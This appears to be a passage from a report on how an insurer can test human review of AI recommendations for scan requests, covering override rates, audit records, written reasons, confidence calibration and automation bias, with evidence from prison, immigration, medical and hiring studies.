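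Both available figures for RisCanvi come from one official, Jordi Camps, who was in charge of rehabilitation in the Catalan prison service. *RisCanvi* (Pascual, 2021) reports his estimate that staff change the tool's rating in only 1% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes him as saying that the tool and the roughly 100 staff who validate its ratings agree in "95% of cases, if not more". Staff may therefore disagree with the tool in anywhere from 1% to 5% of cases.

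Dribia Data Research analysed 220,672 assessments for the official audit but did not report how often staff changed ratings. The "discrepancies" of up to 8% in its report are differences between the live algorithm and the auditors' reconstruction of it, not overrides by staff. Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that there was no measurement of how people handle the tool's suggestions.

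A low rate of changed ratings may also mean less for RisCanvi than for VioGén, where protection measures depend on the score. Prison staff can leave a high RisCanvi rating unchanged and still support releasing the inmate with an electronic tag. An auditor who counted only changed ratings would miss that disagreement. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a reviewer who confirms a refusal and then calls the physician to suggest a new request.

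Poland's job centres used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. The research institute HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the unemployed had no right of appeal. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. These percentages measure opinions, not how often clerks changed a profile, but given such dissatisfaction, a low rate of changes would not have proved that clerks agreed with the tool.

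These are all older tools. *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports significant updates to VioGén, and *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (Ara, 2025) reports that Catalonia would update RisCanvi's algorithm that year. None of the figures comes from a system that writes a fluent argument for its recommendation, as a language model can. Reviewers might find a recommendation with such an argument harder to reject, or they might spot the flaw in the argument.

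Martínez Cristóbal, who analyses both Spanish tools from a legal and sociological perspective, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement. That could explain the acceptance rates, but so could an awkward form, fear of blame, or scores that were usually right.

### When a rarely used override is usable

A low override rate could mean that reviewers agree with the recommendations or that they have given up on overturning them, so the insurer needs to know what reviewers think as well as what they enter. It could give them 1,000 closed requests on the normal screen, with the normal forms and targets, and have an outside researcher ask after each one what the right decision would be. The insurer should never see an individual reviewer's answers.

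Suppose reviewers privately disagree with 50 recommendations. If they override 47 of them, the override is usable, even if reviewers rarely need it in daily work. If they override only ten, something is deterring them, and the researcher can ask about the other 40. Asking reviewers for their opinions may make them more attentive than usual, so the number of disagreements could be too high. The share of disagreements that lead to overrides is probably more reliable, although some reviewers will override more readily because they know they are in a study.

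Daily records can support this result. The software should log overrides that reviewers begin and abandon, and how long each override waits for a signature. The insurer can also look back at a period when the tool had a known fault, as the researchers did in Allegheny County. If reviewers overrode the affected recommendations more often than similar unaffected ones, at least some of them noticed the errors and could act on them. If they didn't, either they missed the errors or the override was too much trouble, and their private answers can help show which. This comparison doesn't show whether the extra overrides improved the decisions.

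## Does requiring a written reason improve decisions?

The insurer could make overrides quicker by no longer asking for a rationale. Whether it should depends on what the rationale achieves. Writing one might make the reviewer think harder before she decides, or it might let other people check her decision later, and a rationale field can do one without the other. If she writes a careful paragraph about the weak leg and the software deletes it after a week, writing it may have helped her decide, but auditors can't use it. If she picks "guideline criteria not met" from a menu, the record is permanent and easy to count, but picking it probably didn't make her open page four.

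The insurer has to compare decisions made with and without the written-reason field to find out whether it makes reviewers think. Someone who wasn't involved in the decisions also has to try checking them using the written reasons, to see whether the field helps others do so.

### What the record should hold

The ICO's *Human review*, a page of the British regulator's audit guidance on AI, asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it. It separately asks them to log reviewers' decisions, apparently including confirmations, and the considerations behind them. This second log is meant to stop reviewers' mistakes from corrupting the system's later decisions. If the insurer's developer retrains the tool on past overrides, it should use an approval that a reviewer granted because of page four but not one she granted by clicking the wrong button. The decision alone doesn't show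 why she granted it.

For the scan, a full record could look like this.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | R-07, authorised for scans | Whether she had the authority to decide |
| Time | Opened 10:02, decided 10:07 | Whether the decision came before the letter |
| Case version | Fingerprint of the file, with attachments | Whether page four was in the file she saw |
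| Model version | Version and settings of the tool | Whether a known fault affected the recommendation |
| Recommendation shown | Exact text, stated confidence and screen layout | What she was agreeing or disagreeing with |
| Initial judgement, if any | "Approve", entered at 10:05 | Whether the recommendation changed her mind |
| Decision | Approve | Whether the letter matches |
| Coded reason | "File contains evidence the tool missed" | How often the tool fails in this way |
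| Free text | "Page 4: new weakness in left leg" | Whether the file supports the decision |

An initial judgement is useful only if the reviewer can't edit it after she sees the recommendation.

Testers can check completeness by sending a case through each of the reviewer's six choices and looking for blank fields. To test whether the record is enough to reconstruct what the reviewer saw, they take a screenshot when she decides. They then add notes to the file, install a new version of the tool, and ask a colleague to rebuild the screen from the record alone. This catches records that store a link to the recommendation instead of its text, which is a common shortcut. Once the tool rereads the file, the link leads to the new recommendation. If that recommendation is to approve, a reviewer who approved the case against the original recommendation will appear to have agreed with the tool.

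Nobody should be able to alter the record unnoticed. One method is to calculate a fingerprint for each record from its contents and the fingerprint of the record before it:

fingerprint(*n*) = F(record *n*, fingerprint(*n* − 1))

If somebody changes record 500, its fingerprint and every later one no longer match. An administrator could recalculate them all, so the insurer should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every evening. Testers then change a word, delete a record, insert a backdated one and remove the last ten. The last test requires the outside copy, because a chain that ends ten records early is still consistent. When a reviewer corrects a mistake, the software should add a new record and keep the old one. These measures don't show that what the reviewer originally wrote was true.

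### Testing the reason itself

A compulsory field guarantees only that somebody entered something. Testers can submit a space, a full stop, "n/a" or a row of x's, and programmers can block each of them, but a minimum length mostly produces longer filler. In *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Grizzle and colleagues (2007) examined nearly 300,000 overrides at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, where the software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts. More than half of the responses still amounted to no reason, and the researchers judged only about a fifth useful to someone checking the order. The doctors were busy and saw a great many alerts, so these records are weak evidence of whether they prescribed safely, and the hospitals could not have used most of the entries to find out.

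A written reason may not be the reviewer's own. If the screen copies the tool's explanation into the rationale box for her to edit, her refusal will include a fluent justification that she may not have read. Testers should check that the box starts empty. Once the system is in use, the insurer can log whether the reviewer typed or pasted each rationale and measure how much of it matches the tool's explanation word for word. She could still retype a paragraph from a chatbot, so a supervisor might also ask her the same day which page of the file supports what she wrote.

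Repeated wording is a weaker warning sign. If 60 patients in a week have not tried physiotherapy, 60 identical reasons may all be correct. A better test is whether each reason fits its case. The insurer could show a clinician one reason and five files about similar scans, with names and dates removed, and ask which file the reason belongs to. Over 100 attempts, guessing would produce about 20 correct matches and rarely more than 28. If the clinician gets only 23 right, the reasons are probably too general to explain individual decisions. A high score doesn't show that the reasons are good, because "Patient is 52 and plays tennis" would be easy to match but irrelevant to the scan.

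A reason can be specific and relevant but wrong, as when a reviewer writes "No neurological symptoms" and page four of the file contradicts it. Somebody therefore has to compare a sample of reasons with the files. Even an accurate reason may have come after the decision. People are good at defending choices they have already made, so a sound reason shows that the decision is defensible, but not how the reviewer reached it.

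A menu of reason codes is quick to use, and the insurer can count the answers, but reviewers may pick whichever code is at the top. Testers can check for this by shuffling the order. If reviewers choose "criteria not met" 15% of the time when it is at the bottom of the list and 35% when it is at the top, its position accounts for about 20 of those 35 percentage points. A menu can also discourage a legitimate override if none of its codes fits. Free text lets reviewers explain unusual cases, but someone has to read it.

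A short code with a page reference may be the best compromise. The software can check that the cited page exists and that the reviewer opened it, and a supervisor can look it up in seconds. When confirming a refusal, the reviewer could cite the page that shows no physiotherapy. But she could do this without looking for evidence against the refusal, so the code would help auditors more than the patient with the weak leg.

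### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many organisations ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI. This adds to the extra effort that overriding already takes, though it seems natural because overrides are the exception and the tool has usually explained its own proposal.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials using a British immigration tool must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends migrants to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for particular decisions or enforcement action. The report draws on documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. It also says that officials have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one, which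 makes a hasty acceptance harder to correct.

The Home Office described the tool differently in evidence for a November 2024 decision by the ICO on one such request. It said that IPIC only makes recommendations, which staff accept or reject, and that staff have no targets for doing either. The two accounts are compatible, because an official with no target for acceptances may still have a backlog, and a backlog makes the option without a form attractive. The ICO let the Home Office keep parts of the documents secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the details.

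Later coverage adds little independent confirmation. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes a 94-page complaint from August 2025, in which Privacy International argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In October 2026, UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* still listed IPIC among the Home Office's tools and reported the department's reply that AI does not replace human decisions. The claim about unequal reasons therefore rests on one campaign group's reading of government papers. That reading is fairly good evidence of how the tool was designed when officials wrote them, though the rule may have changed since.

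Privacy International's account doesn't show that requiring a written reason changed any decisions, and Privacy International doesn't report how often officials reject AI recommendations. To measure the effect, the Home Office could drop the requirement for a randomly chosen half of its officials, then compare how often each group rejects recommendations and how often those rejections are correct.

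### What happened when doctors had to justify antibiotics

A medical trial shows how strongly requiring a reason for only one option can influence a choice. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that antibiotics can't cure. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, starts from the idea that many doctors already know the guidelines, so teaching them again may achieve little. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to receive any combination of three interventions, or none. In one, called "accountable justification", a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. Another suggested alternative treatments, and the third compared doctors with their peers.

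*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of an 18-month trial covering 47 practices and 248 clinicians. In practices where clinicians had to justify themselves, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits, compared with a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices with none of the interventions. The estimated additional reduction was 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.9 to 9.1).

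A smaller pilot of the same interventions had less clear results. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* compared 3,276 visits in the year before the interventions with 3,099 in the year after they began. For infections that didn't call for antibiotics, prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the three interventions was significantly associated with the fall. All the participants had completed a training module beforehand and may have prescribed more carefully because of it, or because they knew researchers were watching. An insurer whose error rate dropped by the same amount after it introduced a rationale field could easily credit the field with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

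The larger trial had a proper comparison group, so its result is much more convincing. It shows that doctors chose an option less often when only that option required a written reason. The requirement was meant to have this effect, because the guidelines already said the option was wrong. But nobody can say in advance that an override is wrong. If the insurer requires reasons only for overrides, the trial suggests that reviewers will override less, including when the tool is wrong.

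A requirement that reduces overrides may still reduce errors. Suppose it cuts the hit rate of the insurer's reviewers from 60% to 50% and their false alarm rate from 2% to 1%. They then miss 25 wrong recommendations a day and overturn about ten right ones, so they make about 35 wrong decisions instead of 39. If the false alarm rate instead falls only to 1.8%, they overturn about 17 right ones and the total rises to 42. In both cases, five more patients a day receive a wrong answer that a reviewer would have caught without the requirement.

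### Warning reviewers or holding them responsible

Requiring a reason might also help because people who expect to explain a decision may check more carefully before making it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a hiring task. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel managers and used a dashboard that rated applicants. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The researchers planted three errors per job in the dashboard's ratings. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

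A control group received basic instructions. Another group also read that such systems can make errors and that it was essential to check. A third group read that data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per participant | Control | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
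|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsibility group said they felt more responsible, but no measure showed them checking significantly more than the control group. The warned group looked at more of the detailed pages for the first job and spent longer on the most detailed level for the second. They rated their own decisions more highly, but did not choose significantly better applicants.

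Across all participants, those who opened more detailed pages made more correct choices (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 for the two jobs). Careful people probably do both, so making people open more pages may not improve their decisions. The warning led participants to open more pages without a clear gain in correct choices.

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Each group had only about 30 people, and the control group already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room to improve. The responsibility group also never had to write a reason, so the study tested only the expectation of having to. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any experiment expect someone to judge them, which would make the control group feel responsible too. They also cite a flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people who were held responsible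 for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias.

Another of their explanations is that people do better when they are held accountable for how they decide rather than for the result. This only partly fits the experiment, because the instructions mentioned both. Asking reviewers about their process is still worth trying at the insurer. It could ask them "What did you check that could have shown the recommendation to be wrong?" instead of "Why is this decision right?", which invites them to defend the outcome. A reviewer who has checked nothing will find the first question harder to answer honestly.

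### Who should give reasons

The insurer has options besides requiring reasons for overrides and requiring none. Suppose a written reason takes 45 seconds, reviewers make 49 overrides a day, and they refuse 200 of the 1,000 requests.

| Who writes a reason | Time per day, all ten reviewers | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who override | 37 minutes | Overriding takes 45 seconds longer than confirming |
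| Everyone, for every decision | 12.5 hours | None, if both reasons are equally easy to write |
| A random 10%, chosen after the decision | 75 minutes | None on average |
| Everyone who refuses a request | 2.5 hours | Approving is quicker, whatever the tool proposed |

Writing a reason for every decision would take each reviewer 75 minutes a day, and she would have a strong incentive to write the same sentence each time. Requiring reasons for only a random sample of decisions would take much less time. The sample should be drawn after she decides, so that she can't avoid the form by confirming the AI's decision, and she should know the odds of selection beforehand. But sampling would leave most overrides unexplained, which conflicts with the ICO's request for a log of the reasons for them. Requiring reasons only for refusals pushes reviewers towards approval, and the insurer may accept this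 because a wrong refusal does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

A workable combination would be a code and page reference for every decision, with a fuller explanation for a random sample. If each code and page reference takes eight seconds, they would add about 13 minutes to each reviewer's day. They would give the regulator a brief reason for each override without making it easier to agree with the tool. Testers would still have to time the references for both agreements and overrides, because finding a page that contradicts the tool could take longer than citing one that supports it.

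The sample would also show whether writing a reason makes reviewers think harder about the case. If the software lets a reviewer change her decision while she explains it, and records the change, the insurer can count how many changes improve the decision and how many make it worse. Some decisions would improve because she spent another 45 seconds on the case. A comparison group with the same extra time but nothing to write would separate the effect of writing from the effect of time.

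None of the experiments described here compares these policies with a current AI tool that writes its own explanations. Such a trial would randomly assign reviewers to give reasons for no decisions, only overrides, every decision or a random sample. The reviewers would decide closed requests with known answers, and the researchers would measure hit rates, false alarm rates and time. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 50% would take about 390 wrong recommendations per group, even if every judgement were independent. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the trial would need far more than the insurer's ten reviewers. It should also vary whether the tool's explanation stays on the screen while reviewers write, because those who can see it may do little more than paraphrase it.

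## Does showing the system's confidence help reviewers?

When the insurer's tool proposed refusing the scan, it reported 90% confidence. The insurer can show the reviewer that figure in the hope that she will spend more time on doubtful cases and less on safe ones. This works only if the screen shows the number the tool produced, the number is accurate, and she uses it well. Each condition needs its own test, because the tool's number can be displayed correctly and still be wrong, and even an accurate number can lead a reviewer to skip page four.

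### From the tool to the screen

Testers check the display by replacing the tool with a small program that sends chosen values, then reading the screen. For example, the insurer might show whole percentages and colour 90% and above green.

| What can go wrong | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Sends 99.7% | The screen doesn't claim 100% |
| Colour thresholds | Sends 89.4%, 89.6% and 90.0% | Number and colour agree, so no case shows "90%" in amber |
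| Missing value | Sends a recommendation without a confidence figure | The screen says "not available", not 0% or the previous case's number |
| Stale result | Opens a case, then adds notes that lower the confidence from 90% to 55% | The old figure disappears before the reviewer can decide |
| Version change | Installs a version that sends 0.9 instead of 90, or reports a different probability | The screen still shows 90%, or the software rejects the new version |

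A change in what the confidence figure means is harder to spot than a change in its format. If the tool gives the scan a 10% chance of being justified, it is 90% confident in the refusal. If the screen showed 10% beside "refuse", the reviewer would take it for low confidence and look for errors in the cases where the tool is most confident.

These tests start from the tool's output, so they miss faults in the data that reach the tool. British family doctors encountered such a fault with QRISK2, a formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. In April 2016 the software company TPP found that the QRISK2 calculator in its patient record system was producing wrong scores. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the errors could go back to 2009. According to TPP, the calculator, which another company made,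 was already missing some clinical codes before it was added to the record system, and mistakes in translating codes between two coding systems made the problem worse. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), considered the overall risk to patients low, and TPP said most errors were small.

According to a letter to doctors published by Pulse, the scores were wrong when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the data themselves got the right score, as did anyone who used the online version. A tester who typed in data for ten invented patients would therefore have found nothing wrong. Fixing the code left the old scores in patients' records, and NHS England (2017) set out terms for reassessing those patients, including £6.50 per patient towards the practices' costs.

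The insurer should send complete files through the normal route and compare the confidence figure on the screen with one that a separate program calculates from the same file. A language model may give a different figure each time it runs, so testers of such a system should instead check the input the model received and compare the figure on the screen with the logged output of that run. If they find a fault, the insurer can identify which reviewers saw a wrong figure from the review records, provided it stored the confidence with each decision.

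### Whether 90% means 90%

The usual summary of calibration is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). Testers group cases by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

Suppose a tool less accurate than the insurer's handles 1,000 cases.

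| Stated confidence | Cases | Share right | Contribution to the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 80% | 300 | 78% | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 |
| 60% | 200 | 45% | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | 77.4% | 0.061 |

The stated confidence is off by 6.1 percentage points on average, and the 200 least certain cases account for almost half of that error. The recommendation is wrong in 110 of those 200 cases, although a reviewer who sees 60% will assume that it is more likely to be right than wrong.

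The right answers have to come from someone other than the reviewers. If the insurer counted a recommendation as right whenever a reviewer confirmed it, every error the reviewer missed would make the tool look more accurate. A panel should instead decide a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's recommendations.

A confidence score can have a low ECE without helping reviewers find errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which always states its overall accuracy has zero calibration error but gives right and wrong answers the same score. The insurer's tool is right in 95% of cases, so it could state 95% confidence for all 1,000 cases and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help the reviewer find the 50 errors. Another tool might state 99% for 900 cases, of which nine are wrong, and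 59% for the other 100, of which 41 are wrong. It would be just as accurate and well calibrated, but its lower score would identify a tenth of the queue that contains 41 of the 50 errors.

The **Brier score** detects this difference. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The tool that always states 95% scores 0.048 and the other tool scores 0.033. The Brier score also doesn't depend on how testers group the cases. With the ECE, an overestimate at 81% can cancel an underestimate at 89% if both fall in the same group.

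### Subgroups and changing cases

The tool's stated confidence can be right on average but badly wrong for some patients. Suppose the tool states 90% confidence for each of 1,000 back scan requests and is right on exactly 900, which gives an ECE of zero. But 100 of these patients have nerve symptoms such as a weak leg, and the tool is right for only 54 of them and for 846 of the other 900. For the patients with nerve symptoms, the stated confidence is 36 percentage points too high.

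*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calculates the expected calibration error (ECE) within each subgroup and reports the largest value. Small subgroups make that maximum unreliable. In a group of 20 cases, each given 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated tool would have an average gap of about five points between its confidence and its accuracy by chance, and the largest gap among 30 such groups would be much larger.

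Testers also need to know which subgroups to check. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, say that practitioners often struggle to specify them. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, used a test that doesn't require a list of subgroups. It trains models on part of the data to predict where the audited tool's estimates are off, then checks those predictions on the rest. The researchers examined the top three entries from a 2020 skin-cancer detection contest and found that such tools often overstate risk and are poorly calibrated on new data. But no test can assess a tool's estimates for patients who are missing from the data, and one of the two datasets had too few people with darker skin to assess.

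Calibration can also fail without any change to the tool. If a spine clinic joins the insurer's network and patients with nerve symptoms rise from 10% to 30% of these requests, the tool's accuracy when it states 90% confidence falls to 82%. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a similar failure in a thyroid cancer model tested on patients from elsewhere. The model still ranked patients well by risk, but for every 100 bad outcomes it predicted, only about 61 occurred.

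One check before launch is therefore not enough. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict complications using operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013, then tracked the models until 2023. The study covered 1.7 million cases. An automatic monitor prompted two recalibrations of the model for deaths, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmissions model. These recalibrations were designed for the average patient. When gaps in performance between groups had begun to shift, updating the model closed some gaps and widened others, so the insurer should repeat the subgroup check after every recalibration.

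In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems used by one healthcare organisation. Calibration often worsened before the systems became worse at ranking patients. Missing inputs and late data were early warning signs, while the outcomes that could confirm a problem took time to arrive. The study has a single author and doesn't identify the systems, but its warning signs are easy to monitor. The insurer could recheck calibration whenever the share of requests with missing test results jumps.

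### When a language model states its own confidence

Many older tools calculate a probability as part of making a prediction. A language model can instead write "90%" as it writes any other text, and that figure may not reflect the model's chance of being right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside the models tested that tracked the accuracy of their answers, but it was nearly unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence.

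Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on several sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The insurer could not correct this by subtracting nine points from each stated confidence, because the models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task they guessed the age at which a person would die. On average they put the chance that their guess was within one year at 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%.

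Newer models are not always better at judging how confident to be. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Picking one of four answers at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model and one of Google's newest in the test, came last with 0.367.

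Many of these questions, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, have little in common with medical files. The insurer therefore can't use the scores to decide which model to buy, but they show that a routine switch to another model could make the confidence figure unreliable. A new prompt could too, since *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations that found that wording has large effects. The insurer should measure calibration on its own closed requests, with the model and prompt it uses, and measure it again when either changes.

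If the number is consistently off, the software can correct it before showing it. In the example with 1,000 cases, it would show 90% instead of 95%, 78% instead of 80%, and 45% instead of 60%. Testers then have to check the corrected figures on new cases, because the correction is certain to fit the cases it came from. If the only options are to approve or refuse, a corrected confidence of 45% also means the tool is recommending the less likely answer.

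### What people do with a true number

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

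Seeing the AI's confidence changed when people trusted it. Those who saw it chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on the AI about equally at every level. But their final predictions were not significantly more accurate than the others'. The cases that were difficult for the AI were difficult for people too. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so when they distrusted a doubtful prediction, they had no better one to replace it with.

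An insurance reviewer could do better, because she can understand a note that the tool missed. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants this kind of advantage by hiding marital status from the AI in some conditions and telling participants so. This made no clear difference, but the AI was almost as accurate without marital status, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. The experiment also had nine people in each of eight conditions, so it might not have detected a modest improvement.

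### The trial with pharmacists

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. Each compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected the medicine, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. For 15 of them, the AI showed only whether features such as the pill's colour and shape matched. The other 15 also saw a chart of the probabilities behind its prediction. In the 100 checks with AI help, 24 bottles held the wrong medicine. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

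| Situation, with number of bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine, AI says reject (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong medicine, AI says accept (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right medicine, AI says accept (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right medicine, AI says reject (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

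Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the system's confidence protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong medicine. They base this on the second row, where each pharmacist made only two decisions. The percentages correspond to about 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the chart and 23 out of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The third row covers far more decisions and shows the opposite effect. When the AI correctly advised accepting a medicine, pharmacists who saw its confidence chart rejected 5.9% of these bottles, compared with 0.8% in the group that didn't. Per 100 bottles overall, pharmacists who saw the chart caught about one more wrong medicine and rejected about two more correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly lower. At the same rates, in a pharmacy where one bottle in 100 held the wrong medicine, they would catch four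 or five more errors per 10,000 bottles and reject about 290 more correct medicines. Lester and colleagues think the extra checks are worth it, since a wrong medicine can injure a patient and a needless rejection takes some time.

The two groups with AI help saw the same images, but the group with the chart was about seven years younger on average. The figures without AI come from a different set of images. The researchers also included many cases the AI had got wrong, which lowered its accuracy from 98% to 79%, so the probabilities on the chart were presumably less reliable than they would be in normal use.

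Pharmacists with the chart decided faster than those with the plain AI display, but they were more willing to reject a bottle in three of the four situations. This makes it hard to argue that the chart simply made them more likely to agree with the AI. Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

### When the number is false

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) varied how accurate the AI's stated confidence was. In the first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time throughout, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

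People who saw the accurate confidence figure improved on their first answers by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident one. The overconfident AI led people to adopt wrong suggestions more often (41% against 28% on the study's measure), and the underconfident one led them to take its advice less. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it overstated its confidence.

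In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and got feedback on their answers during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. They adopted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong suggestions, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of the right ones, so their results did not improve significantly. This is a reason for the insurer to correct the confidence figure before displaying it rather than warn reviewers about it. Every group saw a confidence figure, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without one.

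### Would reviewers do better without it?

Errors are not spread evenly, so showing confidence could help reviewers spend their limited time on the decisions most likely to be wrong. But reviewers may check less when the stated confidence is high, and so miss errors in those decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, describes a study consistent with both effects. Clinicians made better diagnoses when they saw how certain the AI was, but they did worse when it conveyed high certainty.

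High confidence doesn't always make people agree with an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI judged people truthful or deceptive. Participants' ratings differed from those of the less accurate version by an average of 5.8 points when it was undecided but leaned towards deceptive, and by 39.5 points when it was very confident of deception. Part of this increase may be arithmetic, because a rating near the end of a scale leaves more room to disagree. People may also resist a confident accusation of lying more than a confident refusal of a scan.

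Both sides could be right about how reviewers behave, because the effect on patients depends on where the tool's errors are. The tool in the earlier example gives 99% confidence for 900 cases with nine errors and 59% for 100 cases with 41. Without seeing the confidence figure, reviewers with a hit rate of 60% catch 30 of the 50 errors. If seeing it raises their hit rate to 80% on the doubtful cases and lowers it to 20% on the others, they catch about 35. But if the tool is overconfident and 30 of its 50 errors are in the 99% cases, reviewers with those same changed hit rates catch only 22. With these hit rates, showing the figure helps reviewers catch more errors only if the doubtful cases contain more than twice as many errors as the rest.

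The insurer could answer this question with closed requests by randomly assigning reviewers to see either the tool's real confidence or no number. It should report separate hit rates for wrong recommendations with high and low confidence, then weight the two rates by each group's share of the tool's errors. It should also report the false alarm rate, given what happened to the correctly filled medicines. Asking reviewers how sure they feel is no substitute, because their own confidence may stay high while the tool is failing.

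Confident errors are rare in a good tool, so testers will want to add some, as the pharmacist trial did. But each added error makes the displayed confidence less accurate. If half of the cases marked 99% are wrong, reviewers may notice and stop believing the figure, and the test will then underestimate how much they trust it in daily work. Testers should keep the added errors few, spread them over several weeks, and withhold feedback until the end.

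A third group of reviewers could work without seeing the confidence figure, while the software uses it to give them more time for doubtful cases. If this group catches as many errors as the group that sees the figure, the insurer can leave it off the screen and still benefit from it.

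## Does delaying the recommendation reduce automation bias?

Even if the insurer hides the confidence figure, the reviewer may still see a proposed refusal before she reads the file. She may then read it mainly to find reasons for refusing. Delaying the recommendation is meant to prevent this by letting her see the case first. In some experiments, people who saw recommendations later rejected more of the wrong ones, but in others they didn't. Even where the delay works, its effect on the total number of wrong decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong.

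### Five designs

| Design | What happens on the screen | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case data first | The recommendation appears when the reviewer reaches the end of the file | She sees the note about the weak leg before she has any reason to discount it | She scrolls to the end without reading |
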